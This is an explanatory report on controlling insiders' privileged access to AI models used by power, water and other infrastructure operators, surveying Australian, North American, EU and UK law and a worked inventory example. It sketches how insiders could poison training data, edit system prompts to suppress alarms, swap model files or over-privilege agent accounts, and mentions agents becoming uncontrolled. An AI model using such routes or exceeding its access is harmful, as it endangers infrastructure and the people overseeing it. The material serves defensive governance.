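# Insider and Privileged-Access Controls for AI Models in Critical Infrastructure

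## What an insider can do to an AI model in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society needs to function, including power, water, gas, transport and communications. The organisations that operate these systems now use AI models to forecast faults, advise control-room staff and handle office work. Some of their employees, contractors and suppliers can change how those models behave. Insider and privileged-access controls let an operator decide who can make such changes, limit what they can change and check what they have done.

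An insider is a person who has, or had, authorised access to an organisation's systems, sites or information. A malicious insider intends harm, a careless one makes a mistake or skips a check, and a manipulated one has been tricked or pressured by someone else. Australian law calls the risk from insiders a personnel hazard. The *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review* (2025), published by Australia's infrastructure regulator, the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre, describes this hazard as a critical worker acting "through malice or negligence" to compromise an asset's proper function or damage it significantly. A critical worker is someone who has access to, or control of, a critical component (a vital part of the asset), and whose absence or compromise would stop the asset from working properly or could damage it significantly.

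Privileged access lets its holder change how a system behaves, who may use it or what it records. Anyone who steals a privileged account gets the same power, so the controls have to work against outsiders too. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began through one of four routes, including misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*.

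### Where the models sit

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue model, which groups its devices and networks into levels, from the equipment at the bottom to the business offices at the top. In joint guidance with agencies from five other countries, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) used these levels to show where AI is used.

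| Purdue level | What it contains | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplies the readings on which models train |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Some run lightweight models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operators' screens for one process or line | Predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble |
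| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, production management | Predictive models forecast maintenance and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary corporate IT | Language models and agents work on business processes and on data exported from the plant |

Most of the AI near the equipment is therefore predictive. It takes in numbers and returns a forecast or an alarm. Large language models, which take in and produce text, are used mainly in the business systems. Most agents, which are AI systems that produce text and also take actions through tools or accounts, are used there too. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in OT.

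The two worlds are less separate than the table makes them look. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports the results of a 2026 survey of industrial operators by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Thirty-seven percent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the operational deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26%, respondents did not know whether the system could do so. These unknown cases are perhaps more worrying, because an operator who does not know what a model can reach cannot judge what the people who control it could do. Such a set-up typically joins an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, none of which documents whether the combined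 system can send commands.

### The parts of a model and the rights over them

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. The model's behavior in use depends on the whole model configuration: the version, the weights, the filters that screen inputs and outputs, the tools the model may call, settings such as alarm thresholds and, for a language model, the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software places before every user's message. The AI data stores include training sets, indexes of documents that the model consults, conversation logs, saved memory and the model files.

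Suppose a water utility gives its operators an assistant that answers questions about pump procedures. Asking a question is ordinary use, and if an operator words it badly, the bad answer usually affects only that conversation. An engineer who edits the system prompt changes the answers that every operator on every shift receives, and most of them will never see the edited text. Prompt injection, in which text that reaches the model overrides its instructions, can give an ordinary user some of the engineer's influence. One user's words can also affect other people's answers if the assistant saves memories or the utility later trains on the logs. Still, the utility should guard the engineer's access very differently from the operators', because only the engineer has been given control over how the whole system behaves.

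A privileged AI role is any role with permission to deploy a model, fine-tune it, set its standing instructions, connect it to production data or administer its data stores. The hypothetical examples below show what someone could do with each permission.

**Deploying** a model means choosing which version runs, and with which filters and settings. A saboteur could swap in a doctored model file or bring back an old version with a known blind spot. An honest engineer can do as much damage by pushing an untested update to every site at once. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre lists human error and faulty updates sent out at scale among the causes of the past year's most notable disruptions. An engineer can also be tricked into installing an "urgent fix" by a caller who sounds familiar. One in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered deepfake-assisted deception aimed at site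 staff, who often approve field changes by phone or radio once they recognise the caller.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, so whoever chooses the examples shapes the model's behaviour. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional operator that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. Someone who relabelled the readings that preceded past failures as normal would train such a model not to warn of the next one. This is data poisoning, which means placing false or harmful examples in the data that a model learns from or retrieves. A careless engineer can cause a similar problem by training on data from months when a sensor was broken, or by accepting a ready-made dataset from a plausible supplier without asking who assembled it.

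**Setting the system prompt** probably takes the least skill, since the prompt is ordinary prose. An insider could add one sentence telling a maintenance assistant to treat vibration alarms on a certain turbine as low priority. An administrator shortening a long prompt might delete the line telling the assistant to ask whether the crew has isolated the equipment. Another might paste in wording recommended by someone posing as the vendor's support desk. A predictive model has no system prompt, but whoever sets its alarm threshold has similar control over which problems operators are alerted to.

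**Connecting a model to production data** determines what it can read and, if it has write access, what it can change. A malicious insider might feed it readings from a source they control, or set up a hidden way to send plant data outside the company. A careless insider, rushing to get a pilot working, might give the model a service account (an account used by software rather than a person) with far wider rights than the pilot needs, and never reduce them. If the model is an agent, it can then act on anything that account can reach. A manipulated insider might approve a connector, believing it came from the equipment's manufacturer.

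**Administering the data stores** gives a person control over the information the model draws on and the logs of its use. A hostile administrator can rewrite a procedure that the model retrieves for operators, then delete the log entries that would show the change. The stores also hold data worth stealing. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that network diagrams, asset inventories and safety information have lasting value to an attacker, and they warn that short-lived measurements such as voltage or flow may persist in a model trained on them. A careless administrator can leave a superseded valve procedure in the index, and a manipulated one can export a year of conversation logs to someone posing as an auditor.

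### The evidence on insider sabotage

The systematic evidence on insiders in infrastructure concerns computer systems in general. Its main historical source is Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues' *Insider Threat Study*, published in May 2005 by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. The study examined computer sabotage in critical infrastructure by 49 insiders. At the time of the incident, 59% were former employees or contractors and 41% were current employees, and 86% had held technical positions, according to Digital Insurance's *Profile of the Insider*. FCW's *Revenge of the nerds* (2005) quotes the study as finding that "almost all" had received administrator or other privileged access on joining.

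Bad experiences at work triggered most of the attacks. Dawn Cappelli, who co-wrote the study, told PropertyCasualty360 (2005) that some organisations did not disable access at all when they dismissed someone, while others tried to but missed one gap, which the insider found. Just under a third of the 49 insiders had an arrest record, so a police records check would have found nothing on most of them.

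The wider project behind the study collected 150 cases from 1996 to 2002, according to CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, so the cases predate cloud services and modern AI. The researchers counted only insiders who intentionally exceeded or misused their access, as defined in the National Threat Assessment Center's *Insider Threat Study* pages, which excludes careless and manipulated people. Because the researchers started with saboteurs, their work shows that most saboteurs had been given privileged access, but not how often people with such access commit sabotage, which is presumably very rare. The finding about people who leave an organisation seems most likely to still apply, since it depends on how organisations handle departures and hardly at all on the technology.

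In a 2026 simulation study of power grids, Chee-Wooi Ten and colleagues at Michigan Technological University and the University of Michigan-Dearborn modelled a transmission system as a set of states, from normal operation to serious compromise, and estimated each state's long-run probability and the severity of its consequences. According to KeAi Publishing's summary, *How insider threats reshape cybersecurity risks in power grids*, an outside attacker may have to cross several barriers to reach sensitive equipment, while an insider, or an outsider with an insider's help, can reach a high-impact state through fewer and more probable steps. A short trail of suspicious events therefore does not mean the risk is small, which is a problem for monitoring that waits for such events to accumulate.

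The team then simulated several defences. Zero-trust segmentation, which divides a network into zones and trusts no connection by default, cut modelled exposure to cyber compromise by 68.55%. It also achieved the best overall score, which weighs all the risks together, but that was only a 7.6% improvement over the baseline. Privileged access workstations, separate computers reserved for administrators' work, did more to reduce the risk from the coupling of digital and physical systems, cutting that modelled exposure by 45.58%. No single measure substantially reduced every major risk, and the preferred one changed with the assumed mix of external, insider and supply-chain threats. These results support combining defences, but they come from a model grid, and an operator should not expect the same gains in a real control room.

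Australia's official risk review is broader and closer to daily practice. In the personnel chapter of the 2025 edition, the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre first describes accidents that disrupted emergency calls, delayed trains and flights, and stopped customers from paying. It then discusses contractors, who often hold privileged access without the vetting and security training that permanent staff receive, and who may keep sensitive information after they leave. The chapter also covers over-reliance on AI, which may let critical errors go undetected and cause staff to lose the skills they would need if the automation failed. In an international study the Centre cites, about half of the Australians surveyed had put sensitive company data into public AI tools.

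Manipulated insiders get much more attention than they did in 2005. The Centre describes one case in which attackers used deepfake personas to apply for remote IT and cyber security jobs. In another, an employee joined a video meeting with faked versions of the company's leaders and downloaded an extension on their instructions. Both deceptions put malware on the victims' systems. Attackers also still use the older method of recruiting insiders. A separate Australian advisory for the water sector, quoted in WaterISAC's *Australian Risk Advisory for Critical Infrastructure*, calls trusted insiders "one of the most attractive targets for external threat actors" because money or ideology can win them over.

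The Centre ranked its risks by plausibility and by damage, and no personnel risk made the top five on either list. But third-party cyber risk ranked first for plausibility, and much of it comes from suppliers with access to their clients' data and networks, whom this report counts as insiders. The 2026 edition gives AI more weight and, according to *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026), calls it a "dominant threat multiplier". Mills concludes that, in practice, personnel security now includes governing how operators deploy AI tools.

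### Why AI changes the problem

Administrators could always do great harm, and the older safeguards still apply to AI systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC name access control, auditing and encryption. But AI changes the risk in two ways, and the first is that one change can have effects in more places. A technician who alters one pump's settings affects only that pump, while someone who adds a sentence to a system prompt, or a batch of mislabelled examples to a training set, can alter the model's behaviour everywhere the operator uses it, without touching the equipment.

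Tampering with a model may look like ordinary model error. A model's accuracy drifts as conditions in the plant move away from the training data. Language models sometimes invent facts, and their engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. When a maintenance model misses a failing bearing, the engineer on duty can think of several innocent explanations and will probably accept one of them. Tampering can also be hard to find by inspecting the model. Anyone can compare a system prompt with the approved text, but fine-tuning spreads its effect across a very large number of weights, and no one can tell from reading them what the model has learned to ignore.

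The harm an insider can do depends on the safeguards between the model and the equipment. If the model only advises, a person still decides what to do, though this safeguard weakens as staff come to trust the model and stop checking it. Conventional protection systems can also trip a machine that runs outside its limits.

The 2005 finding about former employees also applies to AI models, but in a different way. Closing a leaver's account on the last day stops that person from making further changes, but the model will go on using a sentence they had already added to the system prompt, or training examples they relabelled before the last round of fine-tuning, until somebody finds them.

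## What the law requires of operators

Operators in Australia, North America, the European Union and the UK are all legally required to control who can access their systems. Among the main laws, only the EU's AI Act sets duties specifically for AI. The others cover systems, information and people, so they apply to a model only if it fits one of those categories, which is often a matter of interpretation. An operator has to decide whether its model fits before it can tell which of its AI engineers the law covers.

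### Australia's two tiers of rules

Australia's main statute is the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*. Part 2A requires the organisations responsible for certain assets to adopt, maintain and comply with a critical infrastructure risk management program (CIRMP), a written plan for identifying hazards to the asset and reducing the resulting risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The details are in Rules made by the Minister for Home Affairs, which took effect in 2023 and cover four kinds of hazard: cyber and information security, personnel, supply chain, and physical and natural. As a baseline, an operator must identify its critical workers and give them access to critical components only after judging them suitable.

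A stricter tier of rules, the enhanced rules, commenced on 10 June 2026. *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program*, a guide from the Australian infrastructure regulator CISC, lists the nine classes of asset they apply to: electricity, gas, liquid fuel, energy market operators, water, broadcasting, domain name systems, freight infrastructure and freight services. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program* (2026), the government's impact analysis, counts 627 program records in these classes, 348 of them for electricity. One company can hold several records, and the count omits operators that had failed to file their annual attestation.

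The enhanced rules add to the baseline. These are the parts that bear most on AI models and the people who run them.

| Section | Risks the operator must address | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 6A | Offshore or remote access to critical components and business critical data; foreign ownership, control or influence | 10 June 2027 |
| 8A(2) | Unpatched and obsolete systems; harmful deployment or hosting of emerging technology; use of such technology against the asset | 10 June 2027 |
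| 9A(2) | Unauthorised or unsupervised access to critical components; compromise or misuse of credentials and privileged access; access by people other than critical workers; arrivals and departures of critical workers | 10 June 2027 |
| 9A(3)–(7) | Unsuitable critical workers, through background checks and continuing assessment | 10 June 2028 |
| 8B and 8C | Stolen credentials; attackers moving from one system to another | 10 June 2028 |
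| 10A | Dependence on major suppliers, including their access to and control over the asset | 10 June 2028 |

If an asset becomes critical infrastructure after the rules commenced, its 12 or 24 months run from that later date. An operator that fails to maintain, update or comply with its program faces a civil penalty of up to 200 penalty units. *Security of Critical Infrastructure*, by the law firm Corrs, put the maximum at $330,000 for a corporation.

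Section 9A(2) is the closest the Australian rules come to a law on privileged AI roles. Suppose the water utility's pump assistant counts as a critical component. An engineer who can publish a new system prompt with nobody watching has unsupervised access to it, and using that access to hide an alarm is misuse of privileged access. The utility must also manage the access of a data scientist who can open the document index, even if it has never classed that person as a critical worker. The duty about departures plausibly extends to what people leave behind in a prompt or training set, although the rule is not explicit about this.

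The final rules give operators 12 months to comply with section 9A(2) and the requirements on arrivals and departures, less time than the draft allowed. The draft in the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on the Exposure Draft of the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program* (2026) gave 18 months for section 9A(2) and 24 months for arrivals and departures, which were in a separate subsection. In its summary of the feedback, *Consultation on the Exposure Draft of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Legislation*, the Department explained that it had aligned every "material risk" to one date, lengthening some periods and shortening others.

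It is also somewhat unclear how much effort section 9A(2) requires. The draft required operators to deal with cyber risks "so far as it is reasonably practicable to do so", but left that phrase out of the personnel subsection, and Corrs' account of the final rules shows the same difference. The Department has said that the principle of reasonable practicability applies to all the obligations. An operator that can show what it considered, and why it did no more, is probably safe on either reading.

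### Where AI comes in by interpretation

Section 8A(2) requires operators to manage the risk that deploying or hosting "advanced, novel or emerging technology" will harm the asset's availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality. The phrase does not name AI, but Mellis and Masila (2026), in *SOCI Enhanced CIRMP Rules require strategic thinking*, and Wong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Australia's Enhanced CIRMP Rules*, both read it as including AI. The draft had covered any deployment of such technology. The final version adds a test of harm, so an operator could argue that a harmless office chatbot is not covered. It also adds "hosting", so it covers an operator that runs a model on its own servers.

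The regulator had taken a similar view before the enhanced rules existed. CISC's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a four-page factsheet, places AI under the existing risk management program. It recommends least-privileged access, human oversight of decisions that AI informs, and continuous logging of a model's inputs and outputs. It also says that operators' duty to report serious cyber incidents covers those involving AI. The factsheet is guidance and is not legally binding. It is also weak on insider threats, because it defines data poisoning as "external manipulation" of training data, which excludes an employee who relabels readings.

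The exact wording of the enhanced rules is in the current compilation of the principal Rules, the *Security of Critical Infrastructure (Critical infrastructure risk management program) Rules* (2023), which is on the Federal Register of Legislation and has effect from 10 June 2026. The register lists the instrument that inserted the enhanced rules, the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Legislation Amendment* (2026), as "No longer in force" from 7 September 2026 and gives no reason. This is probably a routine repeal. Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, an instrument that only amends another is automatically repealed once its amendments have been made, but the amendments remain in force.

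The draft of section 9A(2) protected "critical systems including their components", and defined critical systems to include enabling systems whose compromise could affect the asset. CISC's guide still uses "critical systems" for this duty, but the three law firms all report the final wording as the narrower "critical components". The difference matters for AI because a shared platform for training models might well be an enabling system without being a critical component.

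### When is a model's configuration a critical component?

Under the Act, a critical component is a part of the asset whose absence, damage or compromise would prevent the asset from functioning properly or could cause it significant damage. A critical worker is an employee, intern, contractor or subcontractor of the operator who has access to or control of a critical component, and whose own absence or compromise could do the same harm. Mellis and Masila join the access and harm conditions with "or" in their summary, which would cover many more people than the Act does. The operator itself assesses which components and workers are critical.

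A model's configuration can probably be a "part of the asset". The Act defines assets to include computer programs and computer data as well as networks and premises, and it doesn't require a component to be a physical object. A model's weights, prompts and thresholds are all computer data.

The consequences of losing or compromising a model are harder to judge. At a power company, a language model that drafts letters clearly fails the test, because the company could lose it for a month and still supply electricity. A model that sends set-points to generators passes almost as clearly, since anyone who altered its settings could damage a machine. Much of the AI used near equipment falls between these cases, because it forecasts failures but leaves the decision to staff. Losing such a model would not stop the asset, since the company managed without it before. But the definition also covers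 parts whose compromise *could* cause significant damage. If someone raises the alarm threshold and a generator fails without warning, the damage may well be significant, unless protection equipment trips the machine first or a technician still inspects it by hand.

Whether a model is critical can therefore change without any change to the model itself. On this reading, a forecasting model that starts as a second opinion becomes a critical component once the company cancels the manual inspections that used to catch its mistakes. An operator that decides a model is not critical should record which safeguard it relied on and reassess the decision when that safeguard is removed.

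If the configuration is a critical component, an engineer who can change it alone is almost certainly a critical worker. The engineer controls the component, and anyone who tricked or bribed the engineer could use that control. This is less clear if a second person must approve each change, because compromising one engineer would not be enough to change the configuration. Dual authorisation might therefore reduce the number of critical workers, but relying on that would be rash without first testing whether the second person reads what they approve.

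Staff at an outside AI vendor are harder to classify. A vendor's engineer may have more power over the model than anyone at the utility, but whether that engineer is the utility's "contractor or subcontractor" depends on the contracts. The Department of Home Affairs acknowledges the problem in *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), a consultation paper on reforming the Act. The department says that a definition centred on the operator's own workforce may miss people whose access is material to the asset, and that the link between critical worker and critical component can make the definition circular.

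An AI engineer with privileged access to the asset comes under section 9A(2) whether or not the operator has classified them as a critical worker, so a mistake in that classification does less harm than one might expect. The draft covered privileged access "used by critical workers", but the final version covers access used by individuals, according to both Corrs and Wong and colleagues. The classification mainly affects whether the engineer must pass a government background check or hold a security clearance by June 2028. Section 9A(2) fits an AI agent's service account less well, since no individual uses the account in the ordinary sense. The rules on emerging technology and stolen credentials are a better basis for controlling it.

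### Data centres that run AI

Many operators run their models in third-party data centres, but the enhanced rules do not apply to data storage or processing assets, which are subject only to the baseline rules. The Australian charity Good Ancestors objected to this in its February 2026 submission, *Strengthening CIRMP Rules to Address Artificial Intelligence*. The government had said it chose asset classes based on their importance to other sectors and advice from the intelligence agencies. Good Ancestors argued that data centres training or running general-purpose models meet both criteria. It said that energy, health and finance increasingly depend on such models, so a failure would cascade, and that the facilities hold valuable models and data that hostile states would want.

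The submission's example of a foreign actor who rents computing power in Sydney to attack Australian banks is not its best argument, because the enhanced rule on foreign influence concerns compromise of the asset's own functions, and the data centre in the example keeps working normally. The submission also raises the risk that poisoned data or manipulated outputs could spread from a data centre to the infrastructure operators who use its models. This risk bears more directly on insiders, since a data-centre administrator who can replace a model file might affect several utilities at once. Each utility must assess its major suppliers' access and control under section 10A, but the administrator's employer has no matching duty under section 9A(2).

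The government gave reasons for keeping the list short. In its March consultation document, the Department of Home Affairs said it chose the nine classes for their risk profile, citing intelligence and public reporting on state-sponsored attacks such as Volt Typhoon, a campaign against US infrastructure. The department was not considering more classes in this round, but it encouraged everyone to comply voluntarily. The Office of Impact Analysis' document adds that a targeted scope avoids needless cost and that some excluded assets already face comparable rules. It names the regimes for aviation, maritime transport, the defence industry and firms supervised by Australia's financial regulator.

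Those regimes do little to explain why a commercial data centre running models for a gas network is excluded. The argument from observed attacks is better, but it is backward-looking. AI data centres are quickly becoming more important, so the case for excluding them seems likely to weaken. Corrs expects the Department to consult on extending the enhanced rules to further classes.

A separate proposal would change which data centres count as critical infrastructure. This now depends on who a provider's customers are and what data they store, which the provider may not know. The Department of Home Affairs suggests covering any shared facility with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, with separate tests for large cloud services and government-certified hosts. Commercial facilities typically run from about 15 megawatts to well over 100, so most would qualify. Only the baseline rules would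 apply to them unless the government extends the enhanced ones.

Good Ancestors also asked for guidance on AI-specific risks, arguing that an operator told to "consider AI risk" may not know what to do. The Department has promised best-practice guidance with practical examples for the enhanced rules as a whole, and said in its feedback summary that it expected to release it in August 2026.

### Proposals to redefine workers and incidents

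In March 2026 the Department of Home Affairs said it did not intend to change the definition of critical worker, but by July it was proposing a new one. Under the proposed test, a person would be a critical worker if they had security-sensitive access, operational authority or access to a critical component, or if they held a role that the Rules prescribe. The Department's examples include administrative access to industrial control systems or identity management systems, and authority to configure or materially influence critical functions.

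This test would settle much of the argument above. An engineer who sets the alarm threshold on a turbine model materially influences a critical function, so the operator would no longer need to consider what might happen if that engineer were compromised. The test would also cover contractors and outside service providers. The Rules could then set different checks for different kinds of worker, so that someone who labels training data need not face the same vetting as someone who can deploy a model to the control room. *SoCI Act 2.0*, by Bloch, Rountree and colleagues, advises operators to start by mapping roles with privileged system access, authority over critical functions and unescorted access to restricted areas.

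The proposed change to the definition of "cyber security incident" addresses a different gap. The Act currently defines an incident by unauthorised access, modification or impairment. It is arguable whether this covers an engineer who is entitled to edit a prompt and does so to cause harm, or an approved agent that does damage after reading a malicious document. The Department would clarify that an incident can occur through an automated system, a software agent or an AI-enabled tool. It would also cover serious cases in which an authorised AI system is "compromised, manipulated or materially uncontrolled" and causes cyber-related harm. If Parliament passes the provision in that form, it will refer to AI explicitly.

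The definition would exclude ordinary model errors and configuration mistakes. This is sensible, since a duty to report every wrong forecast would overwhelm the regulator, but operators will struggle to apply the exclusion because tampering can closely resemble model error. Bloch and colleagues expect similar difficulty in telling an uncontrolled system from an ordinary malfunction while events are still unfolding. They note that the wider definition would also lower the threshold for the Minister's powers to intervene in an incident.

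One further proposal would raise the maximum penalty for failing to keep or follow a risk management program from 200 to 500 penalty units, or $825,000 for a corporation at the rate Corrs used. Another would place duties directly on outside firms with material practical control over an asset. Bloch and colleagues report that these firms would have to avoid materially compromising the asset, and that breaches could include misuse of legitimate access and unsafe configuration changes. An AI vendor that runs a utility's control-room model could then be answerable to the regulator as well as to its client. Submissions closed on 31 July 2026, and Corrs' *Security of Critical Infrastructure: Tranche 2 reforms* describes the Department as still considering them, so neither proposal is binding yet.

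### The North American electricity standard

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves those standards in the United States. Version 7 of NERC's personnel standard, CIP-004, took effect in the US in January 2024. It sets deadlines for steps whose timing the Australian rules leave to the operator.

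| Duty under CIP-004-7 | Timing |
|---|---|
| Authorise electronic access and unescorted physical access according to need | Before access begins |
| Check that everyone with such access has an authorisation record | Every calendar quarter |
| Check that accounts and privileges are correct and necessary | At least every 15 calendar months |
| Remove a leaver's unescorted physical access and interactive remote access | Within 24 hours of the termination action |
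| Remove access that a transferred employee no longer needs | By the end of the next calendar day after the operator decides this |
| Authorise access to protected system information according to need, and review it | Review at least every 15 calendar months |
| Remove a leaver's access to protected system information | By the end of the next calendar day after the termination takes effect |

CIP-004 does not mention AI. Its access rules apply to high-impact grid control systems, and to medium-impact ones that outside networks can reach. NERC's definition of the devices in these systems covers only those whose loss, degradation or misuse would affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A model that adjusts power flows in real time could meet this test, but one that predicts a transformer fault three weeks ahead almost certainly does not, however much damage a false forecast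 might eventually do. This makes CIP-004 narrower than the Australian definition, which has no time limit.

The duties on protected information cover more AI work. NERC protects information about grid control systems that someone could use to gain unauthorised access to them or threaten their security, such as detailed network diagrams. If a utility puts those diagrams in a training set or a document index, it must authorise the people who administer that store, review their access periodically and remove it promptly when they leave. Arguably it must do the same for everyone who can question an assistant that retrieves from the index, since they can get the same information. The simplest way to avoid that problem is to keep the diagrams out of the index and the training set.

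### The European Union and the UK

Three EU laws impose overlapping duties on operators. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires operators in sectors including energy, transport, water and digital infrastructure to manage risks to their networks and information systems. The required measures include staff security, access control, asset management and supplier security. NIS2 applies through national laws, so an operator's exact duties depend on the country. Member states had to pass these laws by 17 October 2024, but many missed the deadline.

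The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers threats other than cyberattack, including sabotage by staff. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. An entity's duties begin ten months after its government notifies it, so those notified in July 2026 have duties from May 2027. The entity must then identify the staff who perform critical functions, control their access to premises and sensitive information, and take account of external service providers' personnel. A model engineer could count as performing a critical function, but again only by interpretation.

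The AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Its recitals give water-pressure monitoring as an example. A company that uses such a system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A company that substantially modifies the system takes on the heavier duties of a provider, which can include reassessing whether the system conforms to the Act. Some fine-tuning will presumably count as substantial modification, so an engineer with permission to fine-tune the model could make the company a provider.

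The Act also requires high-risk systems to resist data poisoning and other attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. That phrase describes an outside attacker better than an employee with valid permissions, so the access duties in NIS2 still matter. As passed, the Act's high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Operators can confirm the applicable date in the current consolidated text.

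In the UK, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage security risks. This duty is broad enough to include AI but does not name it. Regulators generally judge compliance against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework, which is not itself law. The framework has a section on managing privileged users, and its 2025 version gives more attention to AI. Unlike Australia, the UK has no general statute that requires vetting of infrastructure staff, though some sectors, such as civil nuclear power, have their own requirements. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend the regime to managed service providers and large data centres, so a large British data centre running a utility's model would have its own security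 duties.

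## Listing the AI assets and dividing the roles

An operator needs to know which AI models it runs and who can change them before it can decide whose background to check or whose access to restrict. It first lists everything that shapes or records a model's behaviour, then ranks each item by the harm an unnoticed change could cause, and then decides who may propose, approve, carry out and audit each kind of change.

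A fictional water utility has 600 staff and three AI systems. A predictor reads vibration, temperature and flow data and warns of pump failures about two weeks ahead. A maintenance assistant, built on a vendor's language model, searches manuals and procedures to answer technicians' questions. An agent turns the predictor's warnings into work orders. This set-up is ordinary. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, uses predictive maintenance with automated work orders as an example in its draft outline of security controls for predictive AI.

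### Step one: make the inventory

Industrial operators already have a method for listing equipment. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025) advises them to decide who is responsible for the list and what counts as an asset, then physically inspect the site and survey the network. It recommends recording 14 high-priority fields, such as network address, manufacturer and user accounts. None is specific to AI, and the guide gives the asset's owner and software version only medium priority. That may suit a pump controller, which stays in one place and has an obvious purpose. But a system prompt is a few paragraphs on a settings page, and without an owner, nobody can say whether its current wording is right.

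For the AI parts, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, an ingredient list for an AI system. They include each model's version and lineage (the earlier model it was fine-tuned from), the datasets, the flow of data between components, and a hash of each model file and dataset. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Almost any change to the file changes the hash, so the utility can check that the weights it is running are the ones it listed.

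The G7 list is voluntary, and its main purpose is to make supply chains transparent. It has no field for an owner inside the operator or for the system prompt. The group considered adding the system's level of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules. An operator should add all three. The example utility's inventory then covers:

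- **Models and weights**, including any the utility has fine-tuned: version, hash, supplier, lineage and location.
- **System prompts, filters and alarm thresholds**: the approved text or value, and the date of approval.
- **Training sets and document indexes**: where the contents come from, and who can write to that source.
- **Logs and saved memory**: what they record, how long the utility keeps them, and who can delete them.
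- **Connectors, keys and service accounts**: what each can read and write, and when it expires. The inventory records where a key is stored, never the key itself.

Every entry names one person as owner and another as deputy. The owner is responsible for the item's accuracy but does not need the technical ability to change it. The best owner is usually someone who would have to deal with the consequences of an error, so the safety manager owns the procedures in the assistant's index even though IT runs the index.

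Asking staff what AI they use will not find everything, so the utility should also check cloud bills, supplier contracts, the list of service accounts and any network traffic leaving the database of plant readings. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and advises operators to list the components that rely on AI as well as the AI itself. At the example utility, the maintenance department stopped its monthly vibration checks on 40 pumps once the predictor was running. Those pumps now depend on the predictor for early warning, which a list of software would not show.

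NIST's separate draft Cyber AI Profile also urges organisations to map how data flows through their AI systems from end to end, according to Farmer and Abutouq of the law firm Wilson Elser. The example utility learns the most from this exercise, which shows that its assistant's index is rebuilt every night from a shared engineering folder. Anyone who can save a file there can therefore change what the assistant tells technicians. The folder's access list shows that 46 people can do this, although the organisation chart suggests that only two document controllers can.

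### Step two: rank each item by the harm a silent change could do

A silent change is one that nobody announces or notices at the time. NIST points out that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to the harm it can do. The utility instead scores each item from 1 to 3 on four questions.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
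| Does the system advise or act? | Gives background information | Gives advice that staff usually follow | Acts without a person's approval |
| How near is it to physical control? | Affects office work only | Guides or schedules work on equipment | Sends commands to equipment |
| Can the utility reverse the effect? | Yes, at little cost | Yes, with significant cost or delay | No: injury, wrecked equipment or lost supply |
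| How soon would anyone notice? | Within a day | Within weeks | Only after months or a failure |

A total of 9 or more ranks as high, 7 or 8 as medium, and anything lower as low. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and adding scores can hide a serious risk. Suppose a model advises planners on which buried water mains to inspect. It scores 1 on each of the first two questions, but 3 on each of the last two, because a burst main is irreversible and the mistake might stay hidden for years. Its total of 8 would rank it as medium, so the utility ranks any item with a 3 on both of the last two questions as high, whatever its total.

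| Item | Owner | Advises or acts | Nearness | Reversal | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's weights, training set and alarm threshold | Reliability manager | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10, high |
| Assistant's system prompt | Maintenance manager | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9, high |
| Safety procedures in the assistant's index | Safety manager | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9, high |
| Agent's prompt, tools and service account | Planning manager | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9, high |
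| Change and access logs | Security manager | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7, raised to high |
| Parts catalogues in the assistant's index | Stores manager | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7, medium |
| Filter that blocks off-topic questions | IT service manager | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4, low |

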